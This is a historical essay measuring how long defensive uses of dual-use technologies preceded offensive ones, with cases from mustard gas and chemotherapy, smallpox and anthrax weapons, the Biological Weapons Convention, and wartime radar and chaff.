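# How Long Defensive Uses of a Technology Have Led Offensive Uses

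## What it means for defence to come first

Many technologies are dual-use, meaning they can serve protective or civil ends and also harmful ones. The chemistry behind a drug can yield a poison, and a program that helps a software maker find faults can also help a thief find them. The two kinds of use rarely begin at the same time. In some cases people protected themselves with a technology for years before anyone used it to harm them, while in others the weapon came first and the protective use followed decades later.

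How long the gaps between defensive and offensive uses last, and which use comes first, are practical questions as well as historical ones. Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. It makes sense only if the order of arrival changes what happens. Some plans for AI safety also assume that defenders will have new capabilities before attackers do. Past cases from biology, remote sensing, cryptography and software security can show how often that has happened, though the answer depends first on exactly what one counts and then on which cases one compares.

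### Leads and lags

The basic quantity is a technology's *defensive lead*, the date of its first documented harmful use minus the date of its first protective use. A technology that first protected people in 1950 and first harmed them in 1960 has a defensive lead of ten years. If the dates were reversed, the lead would be minus ten years.

People who speak of defenders being "ahead" may have any of the following in mind.

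| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Application lead | someone first uses a technology to protect | someone first uses the same technology to harm |
| Discovery lead | defenders learn of a possible attack | attackers learn of it too |
| Diffusion lag | a capability first appears, with a few actors | the capability becomes widely available |

An application lead is a defensive lead in which the same technology is used first for protection and later for harm. The diffusion lag and the discovery lead measure different things, so the three figures can differ, as an invented example shows. A company builds a program that finds flaws in the software of hospital pumps. On the first day, the company uses it to find a serious flaw and starts repairing it. After six months, anyone can download an equally good program. After nine months, a criminal group uses its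 own copy to find the same flaw, and after ten it attacks a hospital. The diffusion lag was six months, the discovery lead nine and the application lead ten.

The numbers need not fall in that order. If one of the company's own engineers had used the program for an attack in the second month, the application lead would have been two months, while the diffusion lag would still have been six. A capability can also spread everywhere and do no documented harm for a generation. Evidence that a technology will take two years to spread therefore does not show that defenders have two safe years. A long discovery lead also does little for defenders who know of an attack but do not act.

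### Deployment time and usable lead

Knowing about the flaw does not repair a single pump. *Deployment time* is the time from knowing what defence is needed to having it in place where it matters, and what remains after subtracting it is the *usable lead*:

$$\text{usable lead} = \text{lead} - \text{deployment time}$$

Suppose 1,400 hospitals own the pumps and technicians can repair 100 hospitals' pumps a month. Deployment then takes 14 months. The application lead was ten months, so the usable lead is 10 − 14 = −4 months. When the first attack comes, 1,000 hospitals are safe. The other 400 are still exposed, and the last of them will stay exposed for four more months.

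A negative result therefore does not make a lead worthless, since 1,000 hospitals benefited from it, but full protection requires a positive result. The subtraction also assumes that both periods start on the same day. If the hospitals learn of the flaw three months late, the usable lead falls by another three months, to −7 months.

The First World War offers a small example of a defence that came before the attack. On 10 July 1917 the German army first fired "Blue Cross" shells, which scattered an irritant dust meant to pass through gas mask filters and make soldiers tear off their masks, exposing them to a lethal gas fired alongside. According to Jones (2014), in *Yellow Cross*, the British had already introduced the same idea with a different chemical, and between April and June they had issued troops in the Ypres Salient with an extra filter against such particles. Those troops therefore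 had the filter some days or weeks before the Germans first fired the shells. The filter was only partly responsible for protecting them, because the shells rarely produced dust fine enough to get through even the older masks.

### Mustard gas and the first cancer drug

Two nights later, on 12–13 July 1917, the same army introduced a second new weapon, and this time the other side was not ready. German guns at Ypres fired some 50,000 shells containing 125 tonnes of mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters the skin, inflames the eyes and keeps the ground poisonous long after it lands. Men felt little at first, so they did not keep their masks on. Jones reports that four British casualty clearing stations admitted 2,143 of them on 13 and 14 July, and that 95 died.

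The protective use grew out of the injuries, as *Drug Combination in Cancer Treatment* (Gilad, Gellerman and colleagues, 2021) describes. Edward and Helen Krumbhaar examined gas victims in France and found that the poison had depleted their bone marrow. In 1929 the pathologist Isaac Berenblum applied mustard gas to the skin of mice together with a carcinogenic tar, expecting more tumours, but found fewer. During the Second World War the United States government funded secret research on chemical weapons at Yale University, where the pharmacologists Alfred Gilman and Louis Goodman worked with nitrogen mustard, a close relative of the gas with nitrogen in place of sulphur. They wondered whether it could destroy a tumour before killing the patient.

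They first tested the drug on one mouse with an advanced tumour, which softened and shrank after two doses. Their first patient was a factory worker known in the literature only as J.D. According to Yale New Haven Health's *Newly found records detail birth of chemotherapy at Yale* (2011), he entered hospital on 25 August 1942 with a tumour so large that he could not move his head, and received the first injection two days later. A month into treatment his doctors could find no cancer, but it came back, resistant to the drug, and he died on 1 December.

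The first injection came 25 years and about six weeks after the first bombardment. Harm came first, so the defensive lead is roughly −25 years. Counting deployment time makes the lead even more negative, because hospitals stock a drug long after the first patient is treated.

The case also shows why a use must be more than civil to count as protective. Chemists had made mustard gas since the middle of the nineteenth century, and in 1886 Viktor Meyer published a reliable method and noted what the substance did to skin. If the lead were measured from any peaceful use, mustard gas would have a lead of *plus* 31 years and look like a success for defence, even though Meyer's work protected nobody. A protective use here means one that guards people against some danger, whether a disease, an accident or an attack. Research for its own sake, trade and map-making do not qualify.

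Treating cancer counts as a defensive use, although one could object that the drug gave no protection against mustard gas. Offence would still come first under a stricter rule that counted only defences against the weapon itself, because Allied troops learned to limit their losses from mustard gas only after the shelling had begun.

### Why the dates are hard to fix

Historians have studied this gap more than most, but they still disagree about its dates. The disagreement over the harmful use is trivial. Britain's official history puts mustard gas in the bombardment of 10 July, which Jones calls a mistake. Accounts of the medical use differ much more. MDedge, a medical news publisher, dates the first dose to early December 1942, which is about when J.D. died. According to the review *Is it time for a new paradigm for systemic cancer treatment?*, the first human experiments were reported from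 Chicago in 1943. HistoryNet's *Debunking the legend that chemotherapy came from a WWII tragedy* points out that the Yale injections came 15 months before the German air raid on the Italian port of Bari in December 1943. A popular story, repeated even in a World Health Organization monograph, traces chemotherapy to that raid, when a ship full of mustard gas bombs blew up and doctors studied the victims.

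Most of this confusion comes from secrecy. The Yale doctors could not publish until 1946, and then wrote from memory because the patient's file had gone missing. Two Yale surgeons recovered it more than sixty years later. British doctors tried a similar treatment in 1942 and withheld their results until 1947. Censorship also delayed reports of the harm mustard gas caused. Stack, Coombs and Rolfe's *Poisoning by "Mustard" Gas* (1920) included a report that two of them had compiled in France in 1917 and withheld for military reasons.

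A defensive lead looks longer than it was if an earlier harmful use stayed secret, and shorter if an earlier protective use did. The definition includes the word "documented" because of the first problem. A lead calculated from the public record is the longest the lead can have been, unless there was also an earlier protective use that stayed secret.

What counts as first is also disputed. In 1931 doctors at Memorial Hospital in New York reported success in treating 13 skin cancer patients with a solution of diluted mustard gas, the war gas itself rather than a relative of it. The work went no further, which is presumably why most histories start with J.D. But a strict reading of "first protective use" probably favours 1931, which shrinks the lead from −25 years to −14. The lead is therefore best given as a range, and the evidence that offence came first is stronger than the evidence for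 any particular gap.

Counting from widespread use gives a different figure. The German army shelled the Ypres area with mustard gas every night until the end of July 1917, so the gas's first use and mass use fall within the same month. Chemotherapy met fierce resistance from doctors who did not believe a drug could cure cancer, and according to HistoryNet it became a common treatment only by the 1970s. The gap between the two widespread uses is therefore more than fifty years. First use is the better default because historians can debate a specific date, while "widespread" has no agreed threshold. The weakness of first use is that one clumsy, isolated incident can count as the end of a lead even if most people are no less safe than before.

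Some harms have not happened. If people began to protect themselves with a technology in 1996, and nobody has documented a harmful use by December 2026, we know only that the lead is more than thirty years. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving these cases out because they have no end date would drop the technologies with the longest leads and make the typical gap look too short. Entering them as exactly thirty years also understates the lead, while treating them as proof that the harm will never come overstates it.

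### The trouble with "offensive" and "defensive"

The German army adopted mustard gas as a defensive weapon. Its commanders had asked the chemist Fritz Haber for something that would stop the Allied attacks they expected in the summer of 1917, and a liquid that made ground impassable suited an army that planned to hold its position. Jones describes it as a "defensive agent". In 1918 the army also used it to seal off the flanks of its own offensives, and the gas caused the same injuries in either role.

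Scholars of war have long struggled to define offence and defence. Their usual term is the *offence–defence balance*, which they use to argue that wars are more likely when attacking is easier than defending. The political scientist Jack Levy reviewed uses of the term in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) and found that writers meant different things by it. Some meant the ease of conquering territory, and others meant the number of attackers needed to overcome each defender, the relative cost of the two sides' forces, or the advantage of striking first. Some classified weapons by features such as mobility. The same weapon can favour attack under one definition and defence under another. Nuclear missiles favour the attacker if the test is how cheaply one side can wreck the other's cities, but they favour the defender if the test is conquest, since few governments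 would dare to invade a country that has them. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be of much use in theory.

Forty years later, writers on computer security and AI have adopted the term without settling its meaning. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) defines it as the relative ease of attacking and defending, and extends it to cover which side gains more from a given piece of knowledge. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it as the investment each side needs to win, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists further meanings, including the extent of damage and the power to coerce. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is "probably not so useful", since the aim is to shift it towards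 defence either way.

Measuring a lead avoids part of this difficulty because it requires knowing only which use came first. It still requires a rule for sorting uses, and this report sorts them by their effect on people. A use is defensive if it protects people from harm and offensive if it injures them or breaks into what is theirs, regardless of what the weapon's designers intended or which army was advancing. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws a similar distinction between a system's capacity to harm society and its use in reducing risks. Under the rule used here, the shelling of 12 July 1917 was offensive, and it would still have been offensive if the British had fired the shells.

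This simple rule ignores cost, scale and justice. It does not distinguish a war of aggression from a war of self-defence, and it does not handle deterrence well, since a weapon may then protect people because nobody fires it. A lead also does not measure how much good or harm followed. Gas of all kinds killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, while Yale New Haven Health credits the cancer treatments that descend from J.D.'s injections with saving millions. Measured in lives, the chemistry of mustard gas may well have done more good than harm, but its defensive lead is still negative because the gas was used at Ypres in 1917 and the drug did not arrive until 1942.

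## Smallpox, anthrax and the first germ weapons, 1721–1972

Mustard gas had been injuring people for a quarter of a century before doctors treated J.D. with a related compound. The order is harder to state for infectious disease. For smallpox, defensive use came before or after offensive use depending on which protective measure is counted as the first.

Smallpox killed 20 to 30 per cent of the people who caught it and left the survivors immune for life. Inoculation gave people the same immunity but killed only 0.5 to 2 per cent of them. A practitioner put matter from a patient's sores into a cut in a healthy person's skin, which usually brought on a milder case. The historian Elizabeth Fenn (2000) notes that there is still no medical explanation for why it worked. The Chinese had used a version of it for centuries. Inoculation reached Britain in April 1721, when a practitioner in London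 inoculated the daughter of Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, who had learned of the method in Constantinople.

The harmful use came in the summer of 1763 at Fort Pitt, a British post in western Pennsylvania. Delaware, Shawnee and Mingo fighters were besieging the fort, and smallpox had broken out inside. On 24 June two Delaware leaders came to urge the garrison to leave. *William Trent's Journal, 1763* records that the British refused and gave the visitors two blankets and a handkerchief from the smallpox hospital. Trent added, "I hope it will have the desired effect." Fenn also cites an invoice for replacing the items, which gives their purpose as "to Convey the Smallpox to the Indians". The fort's commander certified the invoice, and a general approved the payment. Two weeks later Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in chief, proposed the same scheme from New York, apparently unaware that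 his subordinates had already tried it.

Defensive use led offensive use by 42 years (1763 − 1721) if the count starts with inoculation, but trailed it by 33 years (1763 − 1796) if it starts with vaccination, which Edward Jenner developed in 1796.

The positive figure of 42 years is the better one, although the defence and the attack it compares did not use quite the same technology. Jenner's vaccine used cowpox, a milder relative of smallpox, and nobody could have spread smallpox with it. The −33 years therefore measure how long people waited for a safe defence after the attack, rather than when a defensive technology was first used offensively. The men at Fort Pitt did not need inoculation for their attack; they needed to know only that a sick person's bedding carries the disease. Colonists used the same knowledge to protect themselves when they quarantined the sick and burned their clothes.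 Boston's officials isolated two infected sailors in 1721, so the defensive use of this knowledge also came at least 42 years before the attack, and presumably much earlier.

The British may have used inoculation as a weapon twelve years after Fort Pitt. An inoculated person could pass on full-strength smallpox, and in December 1775 deserters told George Washington that the British in besieged Boston were inoculating people and sending them out to infect his army. Washington did not believe it until smallpox appeared among the refugees a week later. One of them, a servant, swore that his master had ordered him onto a crowded boat as his pustules broke out. If the accusation is true, the application lead for inoculation is 54 years. Fenn warns that contemporaries could rarely prove such charges.

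Historians also doubt that the blankets infected anyone. Smallpox certainly struck the peoples around Fort Pitt. A captive who escaped in April 1764 reported that 30 or 40 Mingoes and as many Delawares had died of it, but he dated the outbreak to the previous spring, which may well have been before the blankets changed hands. Another captive traced it to a raid on settlers who were already sick. The historian Philip Ranlet, quoted by Kiger on History.com, thinks the infection on the blankets was too old for anyone to catch. Fenn finds the timing suspicious but accepts that the evidence is circumstantial. The year 1763 is therefore the date of a documented attempt, but no one can date the first successful one.

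Inoculation protected very few people during those 42 years. According to *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries*, practitioners inoculated only 857 people in Great Britain from 1721 to 1727, and 37 in 1728. Many American colonies restricted or banned the procedure because it could start epidemics. Fenn points out that troops from Europe were far less likely to be susceptible to smallpox than people born in America, so it was safer for the British to use as a weapon than for their enemies.

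### Anthrax from vaccine to sabotage

Attackers could use smallpox before viruses were discovered because they could see that it spread from person to person. They had no such knowledge of most other diseases. Davison (2005), in *The Role of Scientific Discovery*, recounts how Luke Blackburn, a doctor and later governor of Kentucky, tried during the American Civil War to sell Union troops clothing contaminated with smallpox and yellow fever. The yellow fever plan could not have worked, because mosquitoes carry that disease.

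This ignorance began to lessen in 1876, when the German physician Robert Koch showed that a specific bacterium causes anthrax, a disease that kills livestock and sometimes people. Over the next two decades, Koch, his pupils and their rivals found the microbes that cause tuberculosis, cholera, plague and many other diseases, and learned to grow them as pure cultures.

A vaccine followed within five years. In April 1881 an agricultural society at Melun, near Paris, offered Louis Pasteur 60 sheep for a public trial. Pasteur described his plan in *Vaccinating for Anthrax on a Large Scale and Successfully*. He would vaccinate 25 sheep twice with weakened anthrax, leave 25 unvaccinated, and then infect all 50 with a virulent strain. The other ten would receive nothing, for comparison. He predicted that all the unvaccinated sheep he infected would die and all the vaccinated ones would live. He infected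 the sheep on 31 May, and a crowd gathered at the farm on 2 June. *E. Pasteur’s Experiments on Charbon* (1882), which uses the French name for anthrax, reports that 23 of the unvaccinated sheep were dead by two o'clock and that another died at three. In *The Life Work of Pasteur*, whose counts differ slightly, the last one died that evening. The vaccinated sheep stayed well.

Another Frenchman, Toussaint, vaccinated sheep against anthrax slightly before Pasteur did. *Louis Pasteur*, a critical reassessment of Pasteur's career, reports that 22 of the 26 sheep Toussaint vaccinated in August 1880 resisted the disease.

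Germany made the first documented harmful use of cultured anthrax. In April 1915 Anton Dilger, an American-born doctor working for the German General Staff, brought anthrax and glanders, a disease of horses, to the United States, which was still neutral but was selling horses and mules to the Allies. Dilger and his brother grew the bacteria in the basement of a house near Washington, and agents tried to infect animals waiting at the ports. Other agents did the same in Romania, Spain, Norway and Argentina. In 1998 scientists found anthrax bacteria still alive in sugar cubes that the Norwegian police had seized during the war.

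Defense therefore led by 34 years (1881 to 1915), or 35 counting from Toussaint. Koch's discovery is the wrong starting point because it protected nobody by itself.

How much damage the campaign did is unclear. *Instances of Biowarfare in World War I (1914–1918)* attributes the deaths of 200 mules in Argentina to it. Davison thinks the overall effect is impossible to assess, because more than 58,000 French army horses are thought to have caught glanders naturally during the war.

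The saboteurs came after the vaccine makers, even though their job was easier. Both had to find the microbe and grow it, but a vaccine maker also had to weaken it without making it useless and show that the weakened form protected animals against the virulent one. Pasteur's trial included the saboteur's whole task, since he had to fatally infect 25 unvaccinated sheep to prove that the other 25 were safe. Davison notes that the Dilgers' methods would have been familiar to physicians of the time, and that researchers in Germany and the United States had shown by the early 1890s that bullets contaminated with anthrax could infect animals. Those researchers were probably studying wound infections, but anyone could see that their results also applied to weapons.

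Technical difficulty can therefore account for perhaps the first ten of the 34 years. The lack of much reason to use germs as weapons better explains the rest. Germany and France led the world in bacteriology and were not at war with each other between 1871 and 1914. When war came, neutral countries were selling horses, which were valuable military equipment, to one side, and the first sabotage campaign began within a year. International agreements of 1899 and 1907 against the use of poison may have added some reluctance, but they did not keep armies from using gas.

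Armies were slow to use vaccines during those peaceful decades. British scientists had a typhoid vaccine by the time of the Boer War (1899–1902), but doctors disputed whether it worked and few soldiers received it. Typhoid killed 13,000 men in South Africa, while 8,000 died in battle. By the First World War the army was vaccinating its troops, and the share who caught typhoid fell from about 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Deployment took well over a decade, even though the army could give orders to everyone who needed the vaccine.

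### The state programmes

In 1916 the German leadership twice refused requests to use germs against people. Other governments were less restrained after the war, and fear of one another drove much of their work. France commissioned a study of germ weapons in the early 1920s, largely because of intelligence about German research. Britain began its own inquiries in 1934, after the journalist Henry Wickham Steed publicised documents alleging that Germans had tested bacteria on the Paris and London underground railways. Germany had only a small, disorganised effort, and in 1942 Hitler banned everything except defensive research.

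The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of poison gas and, at Poland's suggestion, bacteria in war. It did not ban research or stockpiling, and France and other countries reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The ban encouraged advocates of germ warfare in Japan, who took it as confirmation that the weapons were useful.

Japan went furthest. In 1932 the army doctor Ishii Shiro set up a research programme in occupied Manchuria, later known as Unit 731, whose staff infected prisoners with anthrax, plague and other diseases and killed thousands of people. From 1939 to 1942 they also contaminated wells and scattered plague-infected fleas to spread disease. Ishii divided the work into "A-type" research on attack and "B-type" research on vaccines, and his main site produced 20 million doses of vaccine a year. The defensive lead for anthrax was therefore about 51 years, from 1881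 to about 1932, counting only offensive uses against people and not livestock.

The British and American programmes began as a precaution. Jonathan Tucker's *Biological warfare* (2000), a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of a history by Ed Regis, describes how Winston Churchill asked the United States in 1944 for 500,000 anthrax bombs to use if Germany attacked with germs first. The factory for the bombs was still starting up when the war ended. The American programme continued after the war, and by the late 1960s the army had stockpiled five microbes and two toxins.

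One of those toxins was botulinum, which is produced by the bacterium that causes botulism, identified in 1896. A Soviet military laboratory was experimenting with the toxin in the 1920s, and a 1928 report described it as suitable for sabotage. Doctors began injecting minute amounts into patients' eye muscles to correct squints only in the late 1970s. This gap of about fifty years does not strictly count as a lead, because experimenting with a weapon is preparation rather than harm. But work on the weapon still came before the medical use, as it did with mustard gas, and probably for the same reason. Fatal cases of botulism had already made it obvious that the toxin could kill, while it took much more research to learn that a trace of it could safely relax a single muscle.

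### Why attacks were so rare

Many governments prepared for germ warfare, but very few waged it. Infecting people on a large scale was technically very difficult. Ishii's programme employed more than 10,000 people and developed nine kinds of biological bomb, but he testified after the war that none was satisfactory. The difficulty had largely gone by 1964, when American trials over the Pacific, with caged monkeys as targets, showed that an attack on a whole city was feasible, but the United States still did not use the weapons.

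Regis thinks germs made bad weapons because they are invisible and slow and cannot shock an enemy into surrendering. Tucker replies that an unseen threat may be more demoralising and that a delayed effect suits sabotage. Each may be right about a different kind of war. A weapon that takes days to work is useless to a general who must capture a position that afternoon. But the British at Fort Pitt and the Germans in 1915 wanted a cheap weapon whose use they could deny, and the delay helped with that. The delay also means that the record may be incomplete since, as Tucker notes, doctors may have mistaken some attacks for natural epidemics.

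Tucker gives much of the credit to an old revulsion against poison and disease. The German refusals of 1916 offer some support for this, since they rested partly on moral grounds, but the same army was firing mustard gas at Ypres a year later. Moral rules have also had large exceptions. Emmerich de Vattel's *The Law of Nations*, a standard authority published five years before Fort Pitt, condemned poisoned weapons but allowed nations to exterminate peoples it called savage. The taboo seems to have influenced whom armies used such weapons against at least as much as whether they used them.

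Fear of retaliation is the weakest of the usual explanations for this period. It prompted Churchill's order, and it may have restrained Germany and the Allies. But Japan fired some 2,000 germ-filled shells at Soviet troops in 1939, even though its officers believed the Soviet Union was already waging biological sabotage against them.

### Renunciation and the Convention

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile. The administration said the weapons were unpredictable and might start global epidemics. Tucker calls this demonstrably false, since trials had shown the weapons to be fairly predictable and none of the stockpiled agents spread from person to person. He finds it more plausible that American officials feared poorer countries would build germ weapons as a cheap counter to the US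 nuclear arsenal, and wanted those countries to think the weapons useless. Nixon may also have wanted to deflect criticism of the herbicides and tear gas that American forces were using in Vietnam. If Tucker is right about the first motive, the United States gave up a working weapon because it expected to lose more than it gained once other countries had it too.

Talks that treated chemical and biological weapons together had long been deadlocked. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. The British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1969) shows that Britain presented a draft treaty on 10 July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

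The Convention had to outlaw the weapons without outlawing the vaccines. As Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov's introductory note to the treaty (2021) explains, it bans microbes of any type or quantity that has no peaceful or protective justification, rather than listing forbidden ones. A laboratory may therefore keep a strain of anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to make a bomb. Telling the two purposes apart requires knowing what the staff intend, and the treaty provided no inspectors to find out. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly continued its weapons programme.

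## Radar and chaff, 1935–1945

In January 1935 Britain's Air Ministry asked the radio expert Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could damage enemy aircraft. According to UKSSDC's *1935*, a short history from a British scientific data centre, he soon showed that they could not, but suggested using them to find the aircraft instead. Radar therefore began as a defence, and bombers did not use it to map their targets until more than three years into the Second World War.

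### How Chain Home worked

A radar transmitter sends out radio waves, and an aircraft reflects a small part of them back. If the waves go out in short pulses, the delay before the echo gives the distance:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{speed of light} \times \text{delay}}{2}$$

Watson-Watt's memo of 12 February 1935 combined two methods that physicists already used and applied them to locating aircraft. Physicists timed radio echoes to measure the height of electrically charged layers in the upper atmosphere, and they located thunderstorms by finding the direction their radio noise came from. An aircraft 13 kilometres away returns an echo after about 87 millionths of a second.

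Officials proposed a grant of £10,000 but wanted a demonstration first, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*. On 26 February Watson-Watt's team set up a receiver in a field near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, while a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam. The trace on their screen moved when the bomber was 13 kilometres away, according to Science Museum Group's *Radar apparatus for the detection of radio echoes from aircraft*. The transmitter sent a continuous signal, not pulses, so the test showed little beyond the fact that an aircraft gives a detectable echo, but that was enough to release the money. Bawdsey Radar (2024) counts three coastal stations by 1937 and 20 by 1939. These stations formed Chain Home, the first operational radar defence system.

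The stations alone could not have stopped a raid. Their radar covered only the sea approaches and could not distinguish British aircraft from German ones, and two stations often reported different positions for the same formation. Human observers had to track raiders once they crossed the coast, and a separate radio system tracked the British fighters. Hugh Dowding, who led the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command, had the radar stations telephone a single filter room, where staff worked out which reports described the same aircraft and gave each formation a number. They passed the result to regional headquarters, whose commanders chose a squadron to send. A local controller then radioed the pilots a course to fly.

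The RAF began practising such interceptions in 1936, before the chain existed. In exercises in 1934, 70 per cent of the bombers had reached London without seeing a fighter, although the controllers knew the bombers' positions in advance. Air forces of the time thought it excellent if half their fighter sorties met the enemy. During the Battle of Britain, in the summer and autumn of 1940, an average of about 90 per cent of British sorties did.

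Other countries had radar without the organisation to act on its warnings, and gained little from it. In December 1939 a German radar picked up British bombers an hour from the German coast, but its operators had no way to speak to the fighter pilots. More than 100 fighters took off, but fewer than half found the bombers. Two years later an American radar in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft about an hour before they reached Pearl Harbor. The officer who received the report assumed the aircraft were American bombers and did not pass on the warning.

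Britain took about four and a half years to put its defence in place, from the Daventry test to the successful air exercises of August 1939. The Battle of Britain began 11 months later, in July 1940. However, the defence worked only by day. R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Staff, called the night defences of 1940 "almost impotent" in a 1947 lecture, which an American intelligence journal later reprinted with notes as CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*.

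### Radar in the bomber

German bombers then switched to night raids and used radio for guidance. From August 1940 their crews flew along one radio beam and dropped their bombs where a second beam crossed it. This was not radar, because it involved no echo. A later German system was closer to radar, since equipment in the bomber sent back a signal from a ground station. The delay gave the bomber's distance, calculated as above. Jones had worked out the system in advance, and the British jammed it the first time the Germans relied on it, in early 1941.

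The clearest harmful use of radar itself was H2S, a British set that bombers carried to show coastlines, rivers and towns through darkness and cloud. Science Museum Group's *H2S Mk.IIc airborne ground-scanning radar installation, c.1943* dates its first use to a night attack on Hamburg on 30 January 1943. The raid achieved little, and a campaign record in Back to Normandy's *The 428 Sqdn left from Dishforth at 1943-01-31 at 2:12* states that 148 aircraft took part and that most of the bombs seem to have fallen in the river and the surrounding marshes.

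The application lead for radar is seven years and 11 months counting from the Daventry test, or three years and five months counting from September 1939, when Chain Home first operated in wartime. The shorter figure fits the definition better because the test didn't protect anyone. That figure would fall to about a year and a half if the German system of 1941 counted as radar. Chain Home counts as defensive in all these figures because it protected the people German airmen were bombing, even though it also helped pilots kill those airmen.

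Much of the gap arose because radar in a bomber needed a compact, powerful source of very short waves. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. A one-metre aerial can therefore form a beam about five degrees wide with nine-centimetre waves, but no useful beam with Chain Home's waves, which were five to 15 metres long. British researchers had a suitable source in the cavity magnetron, and Bournemouth University dates the decision to rebuild H2S around it to August 1942. Fifty sets were ready by Christmas.

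Secrecy added a little more delay. The physicist Bernard Lovell, who helped to develop H2S, recalled for Web of Stories that in the autumn of 1942 the Americans objected to flying the magnetron over enemy territory, because the Germans might recover it from a crashed bomber. He said permission came only with the German defeat at Stalingrad at the end of January 1943.

### Why both sides held chaff back

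The same worry delayed chaff, a much simpler invention, for far longer. Chaff is strips of metal foil that aircraft drop to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. A strip half as long as the radar's wavelength resonates, so it reflects far more strongly than its size would suggest. The German radars that aimed anti-aircraft guns had a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres, so the British cut their strips to 27 centimetres. One packet of the American version could produce an echo as large as a B-17 bomber's, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023).

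British researchers had suggested chaff in 1937 and developed it in early 1942. According to the official history of the bombing campaign, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the chiefs of staff approved it in April 1942 under the code name Window. They withdrew their approval after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that it would also confuse the radar in night fighters. If German bombers copied it, Britain's night defences would suffer.

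Chaff was no longer much of a secret. It was common gossip in the RAF and had inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. In October 1942 British intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle, and in December an intercepted message showed that they were afraid to use it. The scientist Henry Tizard thought this settled the matter. But the head of Fighter Command still feared for his night fighters, and Bomber Command, which had the most to gain from chaff, did not push for its use.

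The case for waiting grew weaker as the German bomber force shrank. In July 1943 Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, estimated that if chaff had been in use since April, Britain might have saved 230 bombers and Germany 16. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still worried about renewed attacks on British cities, until Churchill personally took responsibility for the decision to use chaff on 15 July. Britain had hesitated for about 16 months and had not used all of that time to prepare. In April 1943 officials had found that the factories were making too little foil, and in the wrong size.

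Germany had reached the same position independently. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* notes that the Germans considered chaff but did not pursue it because they feared giving the RAF a weapon against German radar. The notes to R. V. Jones's lecture add that the Germans had held no large trials and expected to lose more than they gained once both sides used it.

The first side to use chaff would reveal the idea, because the strips fell to the ground where anyone could pick them up. Each side therefore had to weigh its gain against what it would lose when the enemy copied it. Britain had more to lose in 1940, when German bombers were over its cities, and Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, later wrote that dropping chaff on Germany that August would have been "idiotic". By 1943 Germany had more to lose. American officials may have reasoned similarly when they gave up germ weapons in 1969,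 if Tucker is right about their motives.

But the two sides' fears could hardly both have been justified at once. Chaff helped one side's bombers by weakening the other side's defences, so if both used it openly, one of them should have come out ahead at any given time. By 1943 that was clearly Britain. Webster and Frankland describe the long delay as the German bomber force's last successful bluff. This judgement is a little harsh, since a government may reasonably care more about its own cities than about a favourable exchange of aircraft, and British night fighters were receiving new radars that planners expected to work better against chaff. Still, if Portal's estimate is right, Britain lost hundreds of crews because of its caution in the last few months.

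### Hamburg and the German response

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg with orders to drop a bundle of foil chaff every minute on the approach. Searchlights swung aimlessly and German controllers could not direct their fighters. Twelve bombers, or 1.5 per cent, failed to return. The RAF had lost 6.1 per cent in its previous six heavy attacks on the city. At that rate it would have lost about 48 aircraft that night, so chaff probably saved about 36. A staff estimate at the time put the number saved at 78, more than twice what its own percentages support.

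The same use of chaff that protected the bomber crews also exposed Hamburg to attack, so chaff's defensive lead, measured from this first British use, is zero. The four big British raids on the city in those ten days killed some 40,000 people.

The Germans recognised the foil on the second night, during a raid on Essen. By the third night, controllers had stopped trying to steer each fighter to a particular bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the formation's course and height. Over the four Hamburg raids, the RAF's losses rose from 1.5 per cent to 2.2, 3.5 and 4. Part of that rise had other causes. Losses usually climbed when the RAF kept returning to one city, and the bombers flew the last raid through violent thunderstorms.

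German pilots also hunted by eye over the burning cities, a method called Wild Boar. The Canadian official history's chapter *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a radar operator who said that radar had "nothing to do with our success". On 31 August, 38 days after chaff first appeared, the RAF lost 7.6 per cent of the bombers it sent to Berlin. That figure is not strictly comparable with the one for Hamburg, because the flight to Berlin was longer and more dangerous. Losses over all the major raids on Germany from late July to mid-November averaged 4.1 per cent, against 4.7 per cent in the preceding campaign over the Ruhr. Chaff may have helped more than this small difference suggests, because many of the later targets lay deeper inside Germany, though fewer of them had gun defences as heavy as the Ruhr's.

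The Germans had been warned early enough to do better. *Düppel considerations* (Düppel was the German code name for chaff) summarises a wartime German document and lists a conference on the threat in January 1942, 18 months before Hamburg. By January 1943 engineers were looking at a way to tell foil from aircraft by speed. Foil soon slows to a drift, while an aircraft keeps moving, which changes the frequency of its echo. On 10 August 1943, 17 days after the first Hamburg raid, they demonstrated a device that used this effect. The usable lead would have been negative even if every radar had received one that day.

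Germany dropped its own chaff over Britain on the night of 7 October, 75 days after Hamburg. Britain had feared this retaliation, but Germany had too few bombers to gain much from it. Webster and Frankland write that German chaff had little effect, but according to the notes to Jones's lecture, it seriously disrupted British ground radar during one large raid in January 1944.

### Was Chain Home a reaction to the bomber?

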